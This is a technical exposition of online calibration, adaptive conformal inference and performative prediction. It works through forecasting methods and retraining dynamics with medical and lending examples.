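No deterministic method can be calibrated for every sequence of outcomes, an argument that *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits to Oakes. If a forecaster uses a deterministic method to announce a probability of rain each morning, an opponent who knows the method and controls the weather can work out each forecast in advance. She makes it rain if the forecast is 50% or lower and keeps it dry otherwise. It then rains on every day with a 30% forecast and on no day with a 70% forecast. Each forecast is at least 50 percentage points from the observed frequency of rain on days with that forecast, even if the method adjusts to past errors.

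Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can stay calibrated against an adversarial opponent by randomising his forecasts. The opponent may know the probability of each forecast, but she must choose the weather before he draws one. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true". The paper appeared seven years after the technical report.

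A method that Foster published in 1999 shows how randomising helps. The forecaster divides the range from 0% to 100% into $m$ equal bins and uses only their midpoints as forecasts. A bin has an excess if more rainy days followed its forecasts than its upper edge allows, and a shortfall if fewer followed than its lower edge requires. In one version, the forecaster follows these steps each morning:

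1. If some bin has neither an excess nor a shortfall, forecast its midpoint.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring bins where the lower one has an excess and the upper one has a shortfall. Such a pair must exist, because the lowest bin cannot have a shortfall and the highest cannot have an excess.
3. Pick one of the two midpoints at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the size of the excess and the shortfall.

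Suppose there are ten bins. It rained on 54 of the 100 days with a 45% forecast, so that bin has an excess of 4 over its upper edge of 50%. It rained on 48 of the 100 days with a 55% forecast, a shortfall of 2. The forecaster therefore says 45% with probability 1/3 and 55% with probability 2/3. If it rains, a forecast of 45% raises the excess by 0.5, while a forecast of 55% lowers the shortfall by 0.5. Apart from a term of at most 1, the expected change in the sum of the squared errors is

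$$2\cdot4\cdot\tfrac13\cdot0.5-2\cdot2\cdot\tfrac23\cdot0.5=0.$$

If it stays dry, both signs flip and the result is again zero, so the opponent gains nothing from either choice. The expected sum of squares after $T$ days is therefore at most $T$, and the expected total of the excesses and shortfalls is below $\sqrt{mT}$. Using midpoints adds at most $T/(2m)$. With about $T^{1/3}$ bins, both terms are of order $T^{2/3}$.

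Hart's own proof shows that a method exists without constructing one. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, he could announce the probability of rain that it implies, rounded to a grid. The minimax theorem then implies that a single random strategy works against every opponent. The expected average error is at most $1/N$ after $N^3$ days, or 1 percentage point after a million days.

A forecaster can also avoid randomising if the rules let it announce two nearby probabilities and be judged by the better one, as in *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022).

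None of these methods uses any inputs, which limits their value. When Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, ran Foster's method on historical rain data, it ended up forecasting the average frequency of rain every day, as a forecaster who knew only the base rate would.

### How quickly the error shrinks

The theory measures the total calibration error over $T$ rounds, where each round is one forecast and its outcome:

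$$\mathrm{Cal}_T=\sum_{p}\Bigl|\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}(y_t-p)\Bigr|.$$

The outer sum runs over the distinct probabilities the forecaster used. Dividing it by $T$ gives the expected calibration error with one bin per probability.

The table gives the main rates from *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) and converts them into averages for a million rounds. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, so only the rough sizes are meaningful.

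| Outcomes | Total error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant probability | $\sqrt T$ | 0.001 |
| Constant probability within each of four segments | $\sqrt{4T}$ | 0.002 |
| Arbitrary, best practical methods | $T^{2/3}$ | 0.01 |
| Arbitrary, lower bound for any method | $T^{0.54}$ | 0.0017 |

Total calibration error over $T$ forecasts can grow like $\sqrt T$ even when the forecaster knows the true probability. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance of heads for each of a million fair coin flips will typically see about 400 heads too many or too few, an average error of 0.0004 per flip. When the probability is constant but unknown, a forecaster can come close to this error by dividing time into blocks, each twice as long as the last, and forecasting the average outcome of all earlier blocks. This method fails completely if the outcomes are arbitrary.

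The best rate for arbitrary outcomes is still unknown. For more than two decades it was known only to lie between $\sqrt T$ and $T^{2/3}$. Qiao and Valiant raised the lower bound in 2021, and Dagan and colleagues raised it again in 2025, to the figure in the table. Dagan and colleagues also proved that some method achieves $T^{2/3-\varepsilon}$ for a small, unspecified $\varepsilon$. Liu and colleagues describe that proof as non-constructive, but within months Zhang (2026) gave an explicit method in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*. Zhang's method keeps only an eighteenth of the improvement in the exponent, and its running time grows as $T^{3.5}$, which is on the order of $10^{21}$ steps for a million rounds, so for practical purposes the rate is still $T^{2/3}$.

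### Adapting to calmer data

Few real sequences are as bad as the worst case. Liu and colleagues built a forecaster whose error depends on how unstable the outcomes turn out to be. Let $q_t$ be the true probability in round $t$. They measure instability by the number $W$ of segments with a constant probability, and by the total deviation from the median probability $p^\ast$:

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^T|q_t-p^\ast|.$$

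Up to logarithmic factors, the total calibration error is at most the smaller of

$$\sqrt T+(TC)^{1/3}\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt{WT}.$$

If the probability is constant, $C=0$ and $W=1$, so both expressions are of order $\sqrt T$. When the probabilities vary greatly, $C$ is of order $T$ and the bound is again of order $T^{2/3}$.

The bound based on segments is tighter than the other when there are a few large changes, but looser when there are many moderate ones. In the previous section's example, the base rate alternated between 10% and 30% every 1,000 outcomes. A million rounds contain 1,000 segments, so $\sqrt{WT}$ gives an average error of 0.032. The total deviation is 100,000, so the other expression gives 0.0056.

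The improvement comes mainly from a finer grid of forecasts. A coarse grid causes rounding errors, but a fine one normally spreads the outcomes over too many forecasts, each adding its own noise. Liu and colleagues prove that when the data are stable, their algorithm rarely uses forecasts far from $p^\ast$, because errors at those forecasts quickly build up in one direction. Most of the extra grid points therefore add little error. For a million rounds, the grid can have about 1,000 points if the probability is constant, compared with about 100 in the worst case.

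The forecaster does not need $C$ or $W$ as inputs. It starts with a small guess for $C$ and monitors its calibration error. When the error exceeds the limit implied by the guess, the forecaster restarts, and after enough failures it multiplies the guess by eight.

*Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026), written at the same time, reaches the same rates with a grid that becomes finer as needed. The algorithm starts with a single bin from 0% to 100% and splits a bin in half once rounding contributes more error than noise does. After $n$ forecasts from a bin of width $w$, rounding contributes an error of about $nw$ and noise about $\sqrt n$. These are equal when $n=1/w^2$, so, ignoring logarithms, a bin 10 percentage points wide splits after about 100 forecasts and a bin 1 point wide after about 10,000. Each team at first had only one of the two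 bounds, but after reading the other's paper found that its own method could achieve both.

### Recalibrating a model after every outcome

To be useful as well as calibrated, a method has to start from a model that uses the inputs. Gupta and Ramdas do this by updating a Platt scaling map on top of a frozen model. Their online Platt scaling starts with a slope of $a=1$ and an intercept of $b=0$, which leave the model unchanged. After each outcome $y$, it makes three calculations from the model's logit $z$ and the recalibrated probability $\hat q$:

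$$g=(\hat q-y)\begin{pmatrix}z\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A\leftarrow A+gg^\top,\qquad \begin{pmatrix}a\\b\end{pmatrix}\leftarrow\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\end{pmatrix}-10\,A^{-1}g.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the log loss, and the matrix $A$ starts at 100 times the identity. Because $A$ keeps growing, the steps shrink over time, much as they do in an average of all the data, but the factor of 10 keeps them larger. By a rough calculation for the intercept alone, if the base rate jumps from 10% to 20% after 10,000 outcomes, this rule closes 90% of the gap in about 2,000 more outcomes, while a plain average would need 90,000.

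The guarantee compares the method with the best fixed map in hindsight. If the model's probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, the total log loss exceeds that of the best map with $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\le B$ by at most

$$2(e^B+10B)\log T+1,$$

whatever the sequence. For $B=2$, this is about 0.05 per outcome after 10,000 outcomes and less than 0.001 after a million. However, the best fixed map can itself be badly calibrated, for instance if the right correction differs between summer and winter. Online Platt scaling is also deterministic, so the rain-making opponent could still defeat it.

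Gupta and Ramdas therefore add a step known as calibeating, a term from Foster and Hart for improving on an expert's forecasts. Kuleshov and Ermon had proposed much the same idea in 2017. It sorts the recalibrated forecasts into bins, ten in the main experiments, and uses each bin only as a label for similar cases. There are two versions:

- **Tracking** replaces the forecast with the average of all past outcomes in its bin. If the forecast is 75% but the outcome occurred in 85% of earlier cases between 70% and 80%, the new forecast is 85%.
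- **Hedging** runs a separate copy of Foster's randomised method in each bin.

Only hedging comes with a calibration guarantee for arbitrary outcomes. With bins of width $\epsilon$, the expected average calibration error is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{2}{\epsilon\sqrt T}.$$

For ten bins and a million outcomes, this guarantee is 7 points, and the best number of bins, about 16, only lowers it to 6.3. Hart's forecaster, which ignores the inputs, has a guarantee of 1 point. Binning keeps the model's ability to separate cases, but it weakens the guarantee because each bin can use only its own share of the outcomes.

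In one simulation, the true risk alternated between 10% and 90% along a line while the inputs slowly moved along it. The model was trained only on the first stretch and then frozen. As the inputs moved on, its predictions at first only partly matched the true risk, and online Platt scaling could do little except make them less confident. By the end, the model gave high probabilities where the risk was low and vice versa. Online Platt scaling had by then learned a negative $a$, which reversed the predictions and made them accurate and well calibrated.

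The researchers also used four public datasets, rearranged so that the inputs drifted. For example, they sorted 12,000 bank customers roughly by age and trained a random forest on the first 1,000. Online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than the frozen model, a fixed Platt map or a map periodically refitted to all the data so far. Tracking reduced the error further and did best on every dataset, including shuffled versions without drift. The predictions became only very slightly worse at separating cases.

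The refitted map was almost as good as online Platt scaling on the real data but much worse in some simulations with drift. Tracking also averages all past outcomes, so it could be slow to adapt after a late change. These results favour tracking when nobody is choosing outcomes to defeat the forecaster, although tracking does not guarantee calibration.

### Prediction sets that adjust themselves

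Prediction sets allow a simpler guarantee without randomising. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from the standard conformal method described earlier. After a shift, the 90th percentile of past errors may be too low or too high for 90% coverage, so their method replaces it with the percentile $1-\alpha_t$ and adjusts $\alpha_t$ after each outcome:

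$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here the target miss rate $\alpha$ is 10%, the step size $\gamma$ is 0.01, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.1 points, so nine successes balance one miss.

The proof takes two steps. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set includes every possible value and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ must rise. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so $\alpha_t$ must fall. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up all the updates gives

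$$\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1=\gamma\sum_{t=1}^T(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

and because the left side is bounded, the sum on the right cannot grow with $T$. Dividing by $\gamma T$ gives

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With a step size of $\gamma=0.01$ and a start at the target level, the average miss rate is within 9.1 percentage points of 10% after 1,000 rounds and within 0.91 points after 10,000. A poor model gets the same coverage guarantee as a good one but needs larger prediction sets to meet it.

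Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility, with a step size of 0.005 and a model they kept refitting to the latest 1,250 trading days. Intervals with a fixed percentile lost coverage badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The coverage of the adaptive intervals over two-year periods varied no more than chance would explain. Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks in the main comparison from twelve because the fixed method failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

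They also predicted votes in about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 presidential election, with the counties arriving in order of time zone. The fixed method's coverage dropped at each change of time zone, while the adaptive method's stayed near 90%.

Choosing the step size involves the same trade-off as before, and Gibbs and Candès left open how to do it automatically. Some later versions weight several step sizes by their recent performance, and others shrink the step size over time.

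### When errors cancel

Long-run average coverage can look right because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a system that returns the set of all possible values nine times and then an empty set once has exactly 90% coverage over every ten rounds, even though it uses no data and none of its sets is useful.

The bound for adaptive conformal inference gets tighter as the step size $\gamma$ grows. Raising $\gamma$ to 1 tightens the bound after 1,000 rounds from 9.1 percentage points to 0.19. But a single miss at $\alpha_t=50\%$ then lowers $\alpha_t$ to −40%, and at least the next four prediction sets include every possible outcome.

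Calibrated probabilities have the same weakness. In the example with the alternating base rate, a forecaster who always predicts 20% is almost perfectly calibrated over a million rounds, even though the forecast never matches the current base rate. Huang and colleagues concede that calibration alone "guarantees surprisingly little".

One remedy is to require the average miss rate to be close to its target over every stretch of time, not just the whole run. Adaptive conformal inference already provides such a guarantee. Because $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, the average miss rate over any $n$ consecutive rounds is within $(1+2\gamma)/(\gamma n)$ of the target. For $\gamma=0.01$, the bound is 10.2 percentage points over 1,000 rounds, but over 100 rounds it exceeds 100 points, so any miss rate satisfies it.

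Huang and colleagues' algorithm similarly limits the bias of each forecast over every stretch. If it gives a forecast from a bin of width $w$ a total of $n$ times in a stretch, the surplus or deficit of outcomes is at most about

$$nw+\sqrt{n\log T}+\log T.$$

For a bin 1 percentage point wide and a million rounds in total, the limit over a phase of 10,000 rounds is about 490 outcomes, ignoring constants. If the algorithm predicted 20% throughout such a phase while the true rate was 30%, the surplus would be about 1,000 outcomes, so the guarantee rules this out. Over a phase of 1,000 rounds, the same error would produce a surplus of about 100, which is below the limit of about 140, so the guarantee would not rule it out.

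The other approach is to require calibration within groups of cases. If the alternating phases are summer and winter, a team can make each season a group, and the forecaster who always says 20% is then miscalibrated in both. This is an online form of the multicalibration described earlier. For arbitrary outcomes, the total calibration error over $T$ cases grows at best as $T^{2/3}$, but it can grow more slowly when the groups explain the changes. Suppose a hospital sorts patients into routine, elevated, high and critical risk, and each category has a constant true risk. Even if risk jumps from one patient to the next, Huang and colleagues' bound gives an average error of about 0.0035 over a million patients, compared with 0.01 at the $T^{2/3}$ rate.

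The system that outputs either every possible outcome or an empty set can achieve 90% coverage in each season and each risk category, so measuring coverage within those groups would not reveal the problem. Grouping the sets by size would reveal it, because an empty set never contains the outcome. A team should in any case report the typical size of its prediction sets along with their coverage.

Guarantees for groups also take longer to become useful. If a team runs a separate copy of adaptive conformal inference for a group that makes up 5% of cases, 10,000 rounds provide only 500 updates for that group. The bound on the gap between the group's average coverage and the target is then 18.2 percentage points, compared with 0.91 for a copy that updates on all 10,000 rounds.

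The problem also gets harder as the number of possible outcomes grows. In *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration*, Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026) give the worst-case total error over $T$ rounds with $n$ possible outcomes as $T^{n/(n+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With ten outcomes and a million rounds, that is an average error of 0.28, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Their new algorithm does much better when the true probabilities vary in only a few ways. If all ten probabilities stay constant, its bound is about $\sqrt{nT}$, or an average of 0.003, and the algorithm does not require advance information that they will stay constant.

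## When predictions change the outcomes

Most of the shifts described so far would have happened even if nobody had used the predictor. But people act on predictions, and their actions can change the outcomes. Suppose a score correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk of a heart attack, and doctors treat everyone with a score above 30%. If the treatment halves the risk, only 20% of these patients have a heart attack, and a calibration check shows that the score is 20 percentage points too high. If a team retrains the predictor on these patients, the group's new score is 20%. Doctors then stop treating the group, and its risk returns to 40%.

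Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, note that the better a model and its treatments work, the faster the model appears to degrade. They add that refitting may not be the best response. The hospital knows every outcome, whereas the bank sees defaults only on the loans it grants. But doctors deciding whom to treat need to know the risk without the extra treatment. The original score estimated that risk, while the retrained score estimates the risk with the treatment.

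Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. A model retrained on these deaths predicts a 0% chance. Even if ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receives it.

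*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a self-fulfilling prediction can prevent learning even when it changes no outcome. If a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, the records look the same whether or not treatment could have prevented the death.

The problem is smaller when the outcome has already happened before the prediction is made. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, planned to update a chest-pain score with about 14,000 hospital visits at which doctors had used it. They acknowledge that using the score can make it less accurate. However, the score mainly detects heart attacks that began before the patient arrived, which treatment cannot undo.

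### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence their own outcomes, which they call performative. They write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people act on a model with parameters $\theta$. Retraining on the current data then gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\;E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

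where $Z$ is a case with its outcome and $\ell$ is the loss. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same parameters. In other words, it is the best fit to the distribution it brings about.

For example, *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) considers a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat a fraction $p$ of such patients when the score is $p$, the event rate is $0.5-0.4p$. The first score is 50%, so half of the patients get the treatment and the event rate is 30%. Retraining changes the score to 30%, then 38%, 34.8% and 36.1%, and it settles at 35.7%, where $p=0.5-0.4p$. Each retraining moves the score to the other side of 35.7%, at 0.4 times the previous distance.

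Retraining can fail to settle when outcomes respond more strongly to predictions. If the event rate is $0.9-1.2p$ when the model predicts $p$, a prediction of 40.9% is stable because it produces the same event rate. But retraining from 50% gives 30%, 54%, 25.2% and 59.8%, each 1.2 times as far from 40.9% as the previous score. The ninth retraining reaches the lower limit of 0%, and the score then alternates between 90% and 0%.

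Perdomo and colleagues use three quantities to separate these cases:

- **Sensitivity**, $\varepsilon$, limits how much the data respond to the model. Changing the parameters by a distance $d$ moves the distribution by at most $\varepsilon d$. They measure this with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Smoothness**, $\beta$, limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes. Moving the parameters or the data by $d$ changes the gradient by at most $\beta d$.
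- **Strong convexity**, $\gamma$, is the minimum curvature of the loss, which the tracking bound also required to be positive.

If the model changes by $d$, the data move by at most $\varepsilon d$, which changes the average gradient by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Because the curvature is at least $\gamma$, the best parameters move by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. Retraining therefore converges to a unique stable point $\theta_{PS}$ if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, at the rate

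$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_{PS}\|\le\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta_t-\theta_{PS}\|.$$

For the loss $\tfrac12(p-y)^2$, both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 1, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$. The first example has $\varepsilon=0.4$, and six retrainings bring the score within 0.1 points of the stable point. The second has $\varepsilon=1.2$, so the theorem does not apply.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions fails. In the heart attack example, moving the score slightly across the 30% threshold changes the event rate by 20 points, so no finite $\varepsilon$ is large enough and there is no stable point. The doctors have the same effect as the opponent who made it rain whenever the forecast was 50% or lower.

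Smaller steps can help when predictions are self-defeating. If the team in the second example moves the score only halfway to the observed rate each time, it gets 40%, 41% and 40.9%, and the swings disappear. But if the rate is $1.2p-0.1$, so that predictions are self-fulfilling, the stable point is 50%, and a score that starts above or below it moves farther away however small the steps are. (The paper's theorem for gradient steps covers neither case, since it requires an even lower sensitivity than full retraining does.)

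The conditions on parameters rarely hold for neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data as depending on the model's predictions rather than its parameters. This helps because squared error is strongly convex in the predictions even when it is not in the parameters. For models that do satisfy the original conditions, Cutler and colleagues extend their tracking bound to stable points that drift over time.

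### The stable point and the best achievable one

A stable model is the best fit to the current data, but another model might bring about data that it fits even better. To find the best achievable model, Perdomo and colleagues minimise the performative risk,

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

which judges each model on the distribution that it would itself produce.

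When the event rate is $0.5-0.4p$ for a prediction $p$, the expected Brier score is $0.5-1.4p+1.8p^2$. This is lowest at a prediction of 38.9%, which is 4.4 points above the resulting event rate of 34.4%. The Brier score there is 0.228, slightly better than the 0.230 at the calibrated stable point. The higher prediction leads to more treatment, which pushes the event rate further below 50% and makes outcomes easier to predict.

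An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows the same effect for self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose two equally common groups of borrowers would have default rates of 70% and 30% if the bank predicted 50% for both, and each point added to a prediction raises the default rate by 0.2 points. The stable predictions are 75% and 25%. Predicting 83% and 17% gives the lowest Brier score, but produces default rates of 77% and 23%. A bank that minimised performative risk would therefore push risky borrowers towards default, because their outcomes would then be easier to predict.

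The two solutions are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart if the loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex and changes by at most $L$ times any change in the data. This bound can be very loose. In the medical example it is 0.8, while the actual distance is 0.03.

Neither solution is designed to produce the best outcomes for patients. With the first score of 50%, 30% of patients had an event. At the stable score, 35.7% did, because doctors treated fewer of them. Retraining removed a 20-point calibration error but added almost six events per 100 patients. If the treatment had no cost or side effects, doctors should treat everyone, and the event rate would be 10%.

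### Calibrated models and harmful decisions

A model can be calibrated on the outcomes it brings about and still lead to worse decisions than having no model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that has been offering radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital decides to treat only the patients a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, which respond less well to radiotherapy than fast-growing ones.

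Suppose half of a hospital's patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with it and 30% without. If the hospital starts giving radiotherapy only to patients whose predicted survival is above 60%, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls from 50% to 30%. But the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

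A calibration check would at first reveal a problem, because the model still predicts 50% survival for the second group. If the team retrains the model, it correctly predicts 30%. The hospital continues to withhold radiotherapy, survival stays at 30%, and patients who could have benefited from treatment still die, even though the model is now performatively stable, calibrated and better at ranking patients than before.

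A model that helps patients can look worse after deployment. Suppose two equally common groups have risks of 40% and 10%. The model leads doctors to treat the first group, and the treatment halves that group's risk to 20%. The model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and it now overestimates the first group's risk by 20 percentage points. A team judging both hospitals' models by AUC might withdraw this one and keep the harmful one.

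Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not improved any treatment decision. Their theorem covers a single yes-or-no input, which divides patients into two groups, and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. If the model leads doctors to treat one group and not the other, the two groups must have different scores. Calibration before and after deployment then means each group's event rate has stayed the same, so any change in treatment had no effect on that rate.

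With more groups, opposite errors can cancel, as they did in the monitoring example. If treatment helps one group and harms another with the same score, the score can stay calibrated.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data yet make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning that no efficient test can tell the two apart. Stricter tests of the predictions therefore would not show whether a model helps. To find that out, a hospital has to compare what happens to patients with and without the model.

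The most reliable comparison is a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen doctors or hospitals and not to others. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but other changes in care may explain any difference. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

### Withholding predictions from a random share

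Randomly withholding scores can also provide data for updating a model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose giving a random group of patients, called the holdout set, usual care without a score, then training the next model on their outcomes. Because nobody has acted on a score for these patients, their outcomes reflect the risk that the score is supposed to estimate. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute, because doctors did not decide at random whom to treat.

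The cost falls on the patients in the holdout set, who may get worse care without a score. A larger set harms more of them but makes the next model more accurate for everyone else. Suppose that the average cost is $k_1$ for a patient without a score and $k+c/n$ for a patient with a score trained on $n$ cases. For $N$ patients in total, the cost is

$$k_1n+\left(k+\frac cn\right)(N-n),\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad n=\sqrt{\frac{cN}{k_1-k}}.$$

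A population four times as large therefore needs a holdout set only twice as large.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. With 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was 10,271, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313, but the expected numbers of cases were almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, withholding the score would cause between 15 and 35 extra cases. (The researchers had no access to the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with $n$.)

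They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total harm from inaccurate scores and withheld scores grows as $N^{2/3}$ if larger populations also get more frequent updates. Without updates, or with ordinary retraining on treated patients, it grows at least in proportion to $N$. They therefore argue that withholding scores from some patients can be more ethical than giving everyone a worse score. That argument fails where leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable, and it is strongest for conditions that are not life-threatening.

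Withholding scores also slows monitoring. The betting test that needed 67 outcomes to detect a rise in risk from 10% to 20% would need 1,340 patients if only 5% of them were in the holdout set. The comparison can also be contaminated if doctors learn which patients tend to get high scores and treat similar patients in the holdout set. Assigning whole teams of doctors to work with or without the score reduces this problem.

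### Modelling the treatment

A model can instead predict each patient's risk without treatment and with it, which would be 50% and 10% in the earlier example. These two numbers stay correct when doctors treat more or fewer patients, so the model's own influence on treatment no longer makes it look miscalibrated. Doctors can also see how much a patient would benefit from treatment. Lenert and colleagues likewise recommend modelling the outcome and the treatment together, while continuing to monitor the model.

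Estimating these risks is difficult because doctors choose whom to treat. Suppose half of the patients have severe disease, with a risk of 70% untreated and 14% treated, and half have mild disease, with risks of 30% and 6%. The average risks are again 50% untreated and 10% treated. If doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, the observed event rates are 38% among untreated patients and 12.4% among treated ones. A model fitted to these data without severity as an input would underestimate the average untreated risk by 12 percentage points.

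If the records include severity, the team can correct this by weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received. Untreated severe cases then count five times and untreated mild ones 1.25 times, which restores the 50%. But the team can't tell from the records whether anything unrecorded influenced the doctors. The method also needs both treated and untreated patients of each kind. The cancer hospital had treated everyone, so its own data could not have shown who would do well without radiotherapy.

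Some methods try to estimate the risk that patients would have had if the hospital had not deployed the model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, repeating this estimate after deployment gives about the same predictor, so the predictor is stable, although it doesn't minimise performative risk. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a simpler correction, which gives less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This leaves less data to learn from, and the team has to know which outcomes were influenced. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that it is often hard to tell how much a score contributed to a decision, even when the hospital records the decision.

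A hospital could avoid that uncertainty by setting a fixed treatment for each range of scores, but doctors could then no longer use what else they know about a patient. In the United Kingdom, a score that determines treatment also falls under medical device regulation, so developers there offer many scores for information only.
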